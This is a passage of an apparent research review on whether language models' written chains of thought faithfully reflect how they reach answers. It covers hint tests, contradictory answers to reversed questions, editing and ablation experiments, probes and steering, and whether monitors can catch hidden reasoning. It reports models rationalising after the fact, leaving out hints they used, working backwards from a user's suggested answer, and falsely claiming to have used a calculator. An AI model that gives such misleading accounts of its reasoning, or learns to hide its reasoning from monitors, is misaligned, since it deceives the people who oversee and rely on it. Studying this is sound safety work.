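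With the hint from a Stanford professor, faithful@16 was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, but below 50% for two small Llama models from Meta. For hints in metadata, or in black squares that marked the suggested option, faithful@$k$ hardly rose as $k$ increased in most models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omissions of the professor hint mostly reflect incompleteness, because a model that could not report the hint would still fail to report it after more attempts.

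This conclusion is stronger than the measure can support. If 10 of 100 responses that give the hinted answer acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is about 84%. The probability of finding at least one acknowledgement cannot fall as $k$ grows, and it rises steeply even if each response has the same small chance of containing one. A nearly flat curve may only mean that this chance is close to zero. Zaman and Srivastava cite the different curves as evidence that models handle the hints in different ways, but different rates of acknowledgement in single responses could also produce those curves.

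Detection errors make the problem worse. In a sample that Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand, only 36% of the texts that their judge counted as acknowledging the hint actually did. One false detection among 16 texts is enough to count as a success, so these errors matter more as $k$ increases.

Faithful@k also does not show that models leave out hints for lack of space, because it adds more texts without lengthening any of them. Zaman and Srivastava considered raising the token limit but judged this unreliable, because models may stop early anyway. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the texts that left out the hint were longer, and Young found no consistent relationship between the typical length of a model's reasoning and how often it acknowledged the hint.

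Incompleteness also doesn't easily explain some of Zaman and Srivastava's own results. On one set of 500 questions, the metadata hint led Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to the hinted answer 488 times, and their judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in 471 of the texts. When they replaced each of those 471 texts with an ellipsis, only one answer changed. With the hint in the prompt, the answers hardly depended on the written reasoning, so a reader who took that reasoning as their basis would be wrong.

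The objection succeeds against the strongest reading of the hint test, which treats every unacknowledged hint as proof that the written reasoning played no part. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk, but this does not address how much of what the test detects is unfaithfulness. Still, a reader normally sees one text, not sixteen, and if that text does not mention the hint, the reader cannot infer that the hint had no effect.

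### Biases that nobody planted

A critic could say that planted hints are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, using facts such as film release dates or the positions of places. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. Since these questions contain no hint for a model to acknowledge, they compared its rationales with its answers across each pair.

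In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any meaningful sense, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

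Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models, along with one pretrained model for comparison. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of the same type, such as those asking which of two books is longer, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
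- The question with the lower accuracy was the one on which this leaning would produce a mistake.

The third condition helps distinguish a bias from ordinary ignorance. A model biased towards answering "no" should do worse on the question whose correct answer is "yes".

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs, with a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens. Increasing that budget to 64,000 tokens slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With the larger budget, it invented reasons for a yes or a no where it had often declined to answer for lack of information.

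Knowing more facts does not seem to explain the differences between models. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as accurate on these questions as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its rate was 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model's answers to an ambiguous question can look unfaithful, because answering "no" to both versions may be defensible. Earlier versions of the study reported unfaithfulness rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after Arcuschin and colleagues removed more ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is more than the total rate for several models, so the lowest rates may not reflect any real unfaithfulness, but ambiguity is less likely to explain the higher ones. The main findings held for six models in a separate test on places with nearly the same longitude or latitude, where "south of"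 or "east of" is less open to dispute.

Another possibility is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts were inconsistent, as when a model gave two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues think the way the facts changed suggests that the model was looking for facts to support its answer, but different recall could produce some of these cases. Different recall cannot explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, which made up a median of 18% across the models with enough cases to compare.

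Zaman and Srivastava's objection is weaker here. Each of the two texts about the river may have led to its answer, and the model's leaning towards "no" may have affected which standard it wrote down. But besides leaving something out, the first text states a rule about hemispheres that the model usually fails to apply to the reversed question. Anyone who used that rule to predict the model's second answer would have been wrong at least 63% of the time.

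Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, an exam for university students, and examined only the solutions with correct final answers. One problem asks for which whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The solution contains no such examination, so although the final answer, $n = 1$, was correct, the written argument does not explain how the model reached it. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it labelled the deduction invalid.

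Memorised solutions probably do not explain all of these shortcuts, because the same kind appeared in solutions to the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% overall. For each of the three developers whose models they tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary one.

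## Does changing the written reasoning change the answer?

The hint experiments vary the prompt and check what the model writes. To find out whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning itself and see whether the model gives a different answer.

### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four tests of whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its answer. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, and then gave its answer in reply to a separate request.

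In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of the whole people own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. Each test alters chains of thought like this one in a different way:

- Early answering: the researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and ask for the answer each time.
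- Adding mistakes: another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error. The researchers delete everything after it, and the original model writes the rest again. When 24% became 20% in the television example, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
- Paraphrasing: a model that cannot see the question rewords the beginning of the chain of thought, and the original model continues from there. If the exact wording carried information hidden from human readers, rewording should lower accuracy.
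- Filler: the researchers replace the chain of thought with a row of dots. If the model only needed more tokens in which to compute, the dots should help as much as the reasoning did.

Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and the dots did not improve it. The benefit of the chain of thought therefore seems to have come from its content, not its wording or length.

The results of the first two tests varied greatly between tasks. Lanham and colleagues summarised them in a score called the area over the curve. For early answering, let $p(x)$ be the share of answers that match the original when the model has only the first fraction $x$ of its chain of thought. The score is approximately

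$$\mathrm{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

averaged over chains of different lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of answers match with none of the text, 40% with a quarter of it, 50% with half, 80% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. The area over this curve is about 0.4. If the model always gave its original answer, however little text it had, the score would be 0. For added mistakes, $x$ is the fraction of the text that comes before the error.

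| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on ARC Easy. LogiQA has the second-highest scores of all eight tasks, although the chain of thought barely raised accuracy there. The text must have changed many answers, but nearly as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A model's answers can therefore depend on what it writes even when writing it barely improves accuracy.

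An unchanged answer in the mistake test is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may not have used the text containing the error, or it may have used the text and corrected the error in the sentences it wrote afterwards.

### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the simplest form of early answering, which measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, as did models of the same size on easier problems. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model.

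Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model gets 96% of questions right both with and without a chain of thought, its two sets of answers must match on at least 92% of the questions, because at most 8% have an error in either set. With AQuA's accuracies of 28% and 43%, there is no such minimum. A more accurate model will therefore tend to look less dependent on its chain of thought, regardless of how it uses it.

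Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. They found a second problem, which is that a model too weak to solve a task may choose option A whatever the question, and so give the same answer with and without a chain of thought. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, counted how often each model still chose the same letter, and divided the original measure by that rate.

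The faithfulness measure had almost no linear relationship with accuracy before the correction ($R^2 = 0.025$) but a strong one after it ($R^2 = 0.74$), with more accurate models appearing less faithful. The larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less than the smaller ones with or without the correction. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

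Despite the correlation, Lanham and colleagues may still be right that large models rely less on their text when they can do without it. But comparing answers with and without a chain of thought cannot separate this from the effect of accuracy. The mistake test is better evidence, because an error in the text can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. This seldom happened on ARC Easy.

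### One step at a time

A chain of thought can contain both steps that the model uses and steps that it does not. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences in 16 models, including commercial ones whose parameters are not public. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. They also presented each sentence alone and recorded how often the model gave its original answer. These are some of their results for classifying reviews as positive or negative and for school mathematics:

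| Model | Reviews: answer changed when one step was removed | Reviews: answer recovered from one step | Mathematics: answer changed when one step was removed | Mathematics: answer recovered from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

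Basu and Chakraborty describe three modes. In "genuine reasoning", the chain of thought improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", it improves accuracy but no particular step matters. In "decoration", it doesn't improve accuracy and no individual step matters. Their clearest case of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer at once and 96% with a chain of thought.

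The o4-mini result for reviews looks doubtful. With only two possible answers, random guesses would match the original about half the time, but o4-mini recovered its answer from a single sentence in only 1.6% of cases. Many of its replies were probably neither "positive" nor "negative", and the test would have counted those as changed answers.

A low rate of changed answers can also mislead, because steps can repeat one another's results. In one school problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A solution might first say that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain, then that 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. Removing the first step loses nothing, because the second still contains the 9. In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews that contained either one cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. In three models whose answers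 rarely depended on single steps, removing a step changed 3% to 18% of answers about the one-cue reviews and 28% to 35% about the conflicting ones. Some steps that appeared useless seem to have had no effect because other steps repeated their results.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a measure that allows for overlap between reasoning steps. They explain that a step can contribute jointly with earlier steps, so that the answer fails without it, or it can be an alternative to them. For example, altering a check at the end of a calculation changes nothing if the earlier steps are correct, but if they were wrong, the check could still lead the model to the right answer.

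They therefore test each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in the step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. Each time, they cut the text off after the step, add a phrase that asks for the final result, and measure the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full chain of thought. If $\Delta$ is the difference in this probability between the original step and the changed one, the score is

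$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\bigr).$$

For example, changing a check might lower the probability from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 10% when they are not. The score would be (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. The check would seem useless if we looked only at the intact version.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Low-scoring and high-scoring steps alternated within the same text. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half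 of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps.

"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. The text ends right after the step being tested, so the score measures only whether that step affects an answer given then. An early calculation whose result becomes useful ten lines later may score close to zero because the model cannot yet answer with either version of it. This could explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Zhao and colleagues say that the measure may miss some causal paths.

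### Does influence fade towards the end?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about late steps. They measured changes in logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct answer's logit over that of the best wrong answer, scaled so that models can be compared. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and calculate

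$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

A value of 100 means the corruption eliminated the lead, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative value means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly after the corruption.

The tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the average score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic problems about invented categories, such as whether every wumpus is a zumpus, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time but scored −52.5. Its written reasoning apparently lowered its confidence in the correct answer.

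Ye and colleagues call the step with the greatest average effect the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain of thought and report that later steps have little or even negative effect. But by the chain lengths they list, the peak falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and in two others it is the last step. The design also makes late steps hard to judge because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a weak effect at one step could mean that the steps before it were already enough to reach the answer.

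Whether late reasoning steps matter probably depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment that cut chains of thought at points where the model already seemed committed to an answer. The removed steps were mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but included useful work on tasks that needed a lot of computation.

Ye and colleagues used only chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, which can inflate results. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured this inflation using arithmetic problems for which a program can compute the right answer after any edit. They edited a step and checked how often the model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, this rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among problems it had originally solved than among all problems. Three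 other models also had higher rates on the problems they had originally solved.

If $A$ is 1 when the model follows the edit and $C$ is 1 when its original answer was correct, the gap is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. It follows the edit in 72 of those 80, but in only 10 of the 20 it got wrong. The rate is 90% for the solved problems and 82% for all problems, a gap of 8 points. In GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap, perhaps because long problems make both errors and failures to follow an edit more likely. Pan and Pan recommend counting every chain of thought where the right response to the edit is known.

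### The final answer line

Many tests that corrupt a finished chain of thought have a more serious problem. A worked solution usually ends with a line such as "The answer is 18", and a model can copy that number without using the steps. Corrupting the end of the solution then changes the model's answer by changing the number it copies. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed how much this copying affects the test results.

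Garcia took school mathematics problems with their reference solutions and divided each solution into thirds. A program corrupted one third at a time by swapping plus and minus signs, for instance, or by adding one to the numbers. The model then read the question and the solution and gave an answer. Garcia repeated this with solutions that lacked the final answer line but were otherwise the same. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

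| Part corrupted | Solutions with an answer line | Solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

When the written solution included the answer line, corrupting its last third lowered accuracy by 76 points, and corrupting either of the other thirds did no harm. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third did the most harm. The 76-point drop therefore doesn't show that the model depends on the last steps of the reasoning. The model got only 6% of the problems right when it saw no solution, so it was not simply solving them from the questions.

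In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer at these rates:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Bad reasoning rarely led to a wrong answer when the last line was correct, but a wrong last line often did, even when the reasoning before it was correct. That earlier reasoning still had some effect, as the difference between 40% and 2% shows.

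Other models also followed a wrong line at the end of a correct solution. Qwen 2.5-3B did so 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98% and Qwen 2.5-7B 100%. The rate was 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. These figures exaggerate the effect of size, because the wrong line was more strongly worded for the first three models than for the last two. With the plainer wording, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

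The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Garcia also tested problems whose solutions set out the important quantities first and never state the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

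Qwen 2.5-3B followed an added wrong last line 69% of the time even when it had written the rest of the solution itself. But when Garcia stopped the same model after its first step and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after it had written a full solution. A model can apparently need its steps to find an answer, yet take the answer from the last line when it later reads the finished text.

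Removing the answer line can have side effects. Garcia replaced it with a neutral sentence, and one version led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign before 58 of 100 answers. Even with better wording, the change reduced Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption. Among the 76 problems the model solved in both formats, removing the line reduced the effect of corrupting the last third from 97 points to 11. Garcia did not test the largest commercial models, and at 32 billion parameters the effect had almost disappeared.

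Garcia proposes three controls for future studies:

- Measure accuracy with the question alone. If it is as high as with the reasoning, the model may not need the text, and its resistance to corruption says nothing about the steps.
- Record where the text states the answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the answer always appears in the same place, researchers should repeat the test without it.

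### Which earlier conclusions still hold

Garcia applied a version of Lanham and colleagues' method to Qwen 2.5-3B and found that the test's conclusion changed when the answer line was removed. But Garcia's version corrupted finished solutions, whereas Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the final answer. Their model had no untouched last line to copy, and the experimenters did not corrupt that line themselves. The high score for added mistakes on AQuA is therefore still good evidence that errors in the reasoning affected the answer.

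In the early-answering test on AQuA, few answers matched the original until the last two sentences of the reasoning were present. Some of this late rise may have come from the model reading its stated answer. Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always stated its answer in its last steps, which is why they paraphrased only the beginnings. The test still shows that the model had often not reached that answer earlier, but it cannot show which of the last sentences led to it.

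In tests that remove single steps, an answer line has the opposite effect and hides the answer's dependence on earlier steps. Basu and Chakraborty begin with an eleven-step diagnosis whose last step includes "Answer: B". They report that removing one step almost never changed such answers from Claude Opus 4.6-R. If the last step remains, the model can copy "B" whichever earlier step is missing. Zhao and colleagues' deletion experiment may have a related weakness. A step that states the answer is likely to score high, so the half of the text they kept would usually include that step, and the model could have stayed accurate by reading the answer there.

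### Edited and unedited reasoning

An edit is most informative when researchers know in advance what answer should follow from it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule, such as adding up the points in a marking scheme, turns an intermediate result into the answer. If researchers change one item's points, they can calculate the new total and use it to distinguish a model that follows the edited text from one that the edit merely confused.

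Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested changes to both the written reasoning and the network's internal activity. Their models read a list of facts about invented names and followed a chain of two to six links, writing down the name at each step. In one test, the researchers replaced a written name with another and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the network's internal activity at that name with activity recorded when the model had written the other name. This technique is called activation patching.

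In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching did so in 76.9%. The gap was about 20 percentage points on the shortest chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text-editing tests overstate how much a model uses its steps and should be treated as upper bounds. An edited name conflicts with the facts in the prompt, and the model may respond to altered text differently than it would to its own. But the limits of patching may also explain some of the gap. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases.

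A changed answer therefore proves that the model depended on the edited text, but not that it had used the original text in the same way. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, a model that answers 418 after the 68 becomes 78 has used the 78, but it could have got the original 408 directly from the question.

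## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

When a model writes out partial products to multiply 17 by 24, they are part of the calculation if the network could not have reached 408 without them, but only a justification if it already had the answer before writing them.

If a network has already determined its answer before it writes its reasoning, the text is a rationalisation and need not include the true reason. But the text has to contain the steps the network needs when it cannot solve the task without writing. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) drew this distinction, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) adopts it.

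Even when a model has an early answer, the reasoning it then writes may still determine its final answer. A mathematics student may know the result on sight, derive it anyway and hand in whatever the derivation gives. A model's early answer could likewise have no effect on the final one. It could also influence the final answer directly, or do so by shaping the text.

### Why a network may need to write

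A language model has a fixed number of layers; Google's Gemma-2 9B has 42. To choose each token, the model runs the sequence through its layers once, in order, which researchers call a forward pass. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step depends on the one before, the steps must happen in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many fit in one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it from the first layer. A calculation spread over ten tokens can therefore run through as many as 420 layers in sequence.

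One of the puzzles that Dhoot and colleagues used shows the difficulty. The solver starts with 3, multiplies it by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The solver does this three times, using each result to start the next round, so the second round can't begin until the first is finished. The results are 70, 5 and 42. The solver then divides 42 by 4 and uses the remainder to pick an option, with 0 for A, 1 for B and so on. The remainder is 2, so the answer is C.

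The number of steps on paper is a poor guide to how many a network needs, though. Another puzzle is to find the remainder when 42,098 × 4,657 is divided by 4. Long multiplication takes many steps, but the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Dividing 98 by 4 leaves 2 and dividing 57 by 4 leaves 1, so the product leaves 2 × 1 = 2. A network that has learned this shortcut could answer immediately. The number of layers limits what a model can work out without writing, but researchers have to measure that limit for each model and task.

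### Answers that are there in advance

On questions that need little calculation, researchers could often predict Gemma-2 9B's answer before it began its chain of thought. They used probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity (the lists of numbers its layers pass on) as input. The questions had two possible answers and came from four tasks: judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether a social interaction is acceptable, whether two questions are similar, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For each task, the researchers trained one probe per layer on the activity at the last token of the prompt, using 100 questions, then tested it on 150 others.

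On every task except logical deduction, the probe for at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question that the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random one that it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5. Taking the best of 42 layers inflates the result slightly, but not enough to explain it.

The model might still have been like the student who knows the result and derives it anyway. To test this, the researchers changed the activity, a technique called steering. They took the weights $w_i$ of the probe for layer $i$, multiplied them by a number $\alpha$ between −8 and 8, and added the result to that layer's activity $x_i$ at every pass:

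$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha w_i.$$

The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. The harder they pushed, the more often its answer changed.

GPT-4 then classified 69 of the responses about sport from the strongest settings. In 34 of them, the stated facts were true but the answer did not follow. For example, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then called it plausible that Rooney threw a touchdown in the Super Bowl. In another 31, the wrong answer followed from a false statement, such as that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. The push seems to have changed the answer directly in the first group and by way of the written reasoning in the second.

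Another possible explanation for the second group is that steering changed the network's representation of facts about sport as well as its answer, so the text accurately reflected the corrupted facts. Random corruption would seldom produce this pattern, because the false fact has to connect the right player with the right sport. But steering towards "yes" might make the model more likely to affirm any sentence it was writing, including a false one about bicycle kicks. The experiment also doesn't show how often the network's own early answers override its reasoning, because the experimenters forced the early answer.

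Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the contradictory pairs they collected, and call it implicit post-hoc rationalisation.

### Working backwards from a hint

Researchers at Anthropic have traced a case of this kind inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how features of the network's activity contribute to a particular token. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model cannot calculate such a cosine directly, but it wrote a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the result was 4. Barez and colleagues cite the case as an example of motivated reasoning.

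According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested, and the model wrote a derivation that ended in the new number.

The model did not treat every suggestion this way. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it kept to the correct result whatever the user suggested, and the graph showed it taking the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine and had no suggestion to work from, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in that graph, though they could not rule out one that their method missed. If the model guessed, its written reasoning neither computed the answer nor justified one chosen beforehand.

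The backwards derivation might well pass the editing tests of the previous section. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model could multiply that by 5 and answer 3. The answer would depend on the text, but the text would still be wrong about where the 0.8 came from. An editing test measures only the effects of a written step, so it cannot detect a false account of the step's origin.

The evidence consists of a few prompts that the researchers chose with a clear idea of what they might find. The graphs did not show why the network used the hint.

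### Arithmetic and harder questions

The results differ for multi-step arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used controlled problems to test when a model's answer is determined and how strongly the chain of thought affects it. The models computed the intermediate results, and then the answer, as they wrote the chain of thought. They had not derived an answer when they finished reading the problem.

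This fits the results for Gemma-2 9B better than it may seem to. Logical deduction, the exception in those results, also tends to take several steps, while a network can judge a sentence about a footballer from two stored facts. The models and methods differ, so the agreement is only suggestive.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written chains faithfully reflect the model's internal computation. That seems right for the intermediate results, since the model computes a value such as 68 shortly before writing it and then uses it. The conclusion may not hold for problems with a hint, where a model can work backward from the answer to the intermediate result it writes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

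Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how difficulty changes the role of the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step and had the model write the rest again, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The error might be a wrong number, a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, or a false analogy. Sometimes the model reached the correct answer anyway, either by ignoring the error or by pointing it out and correcting it. Otherwise they counted it as having followed the error. These are the rates at which three models did so, with their accuracy on the unaltered task in brackets:

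| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In every row, the model followed more errors on the tasks where it was less accurate. This holds for the DeepSeek model, which was more accurate on exam questions than on school mathematics and followed fewer errors on them. Jia and Mu describe the model as an exception because of this second result, but their account predicts it. The model does differ from the others in how seldom it followed errors at any given accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training as a reasoning model, which may have taught it to check its steps.

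The columns differ in the kind of error as well as in difficulty, since the school mathematics problems had errors in numbers and the others had errors in words. Jia and Mu therefore compared exam subjects with the same format and kinds of error. Gemma-2 9B followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. They also put wrong numbers into a harder arithmetic task, and the model followed 64.5% of them.

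In the regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for only 0.8%. That overall share understates how much the kind of error sometimes mattered. On the harder arithmetic task, errors in words misled the model 18.6% of the time, 45.9 percentage points less often than wrong numbers did. A wrong number directly damages the calculation, while the model can more easily disregard a misleading sentence.

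The rates for the hard reasoning tasks are probably too high. Two human annotators checked a small sample of answers that the scoring program had counted as followed errors on these tasks, and found that 40% were correct. In a random sample, the annotators' rates were 0% for school mathematics, 15% for exam questions and 24% for hard reasoning, so the rate still rose from school mathematics to hard reasoning, but by less.

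It is much harder to tell whether a model that reached the correct answer ignored the error or corrected it. The share of these cases labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged them. Even a model that ignores the error may not have settled its answer in advance, because it can return to the question and calculate again.

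Jia and Mu say they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the network's computation. Their results are compatible with a model settling on its answer early for easy questions, but do not prove that this happens. The results do give good reason to expect that a model near the limit of its ability will depend on what it has written.

### Hints that need computation

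If a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, it should also have to do so to follow a hint that is itself a hard problem. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini models. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the test used graduate-level science questions with either a simple or a complex hint. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in the metadata around the question, while the complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to compute the wrong answer. The models often followed the simple hints, frequently without acknowledging them. They followed the complex hints hardly more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the computation.

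Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open-weight models. Each model answered 60 questions, selected at random from those it had answered correctly without a hint in at least two of four attempts. Emmons and colleagues had not filtered their questions this way. The filter roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, presumably because a model is more likely to follow a hint when it can't answer the question without one.

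Their main measure is the excess of unacknowledged following over chance:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{hinted answers without acknowledgement}}{\text{all questions}} - \text{rate of choosing that option without a hint}.$$

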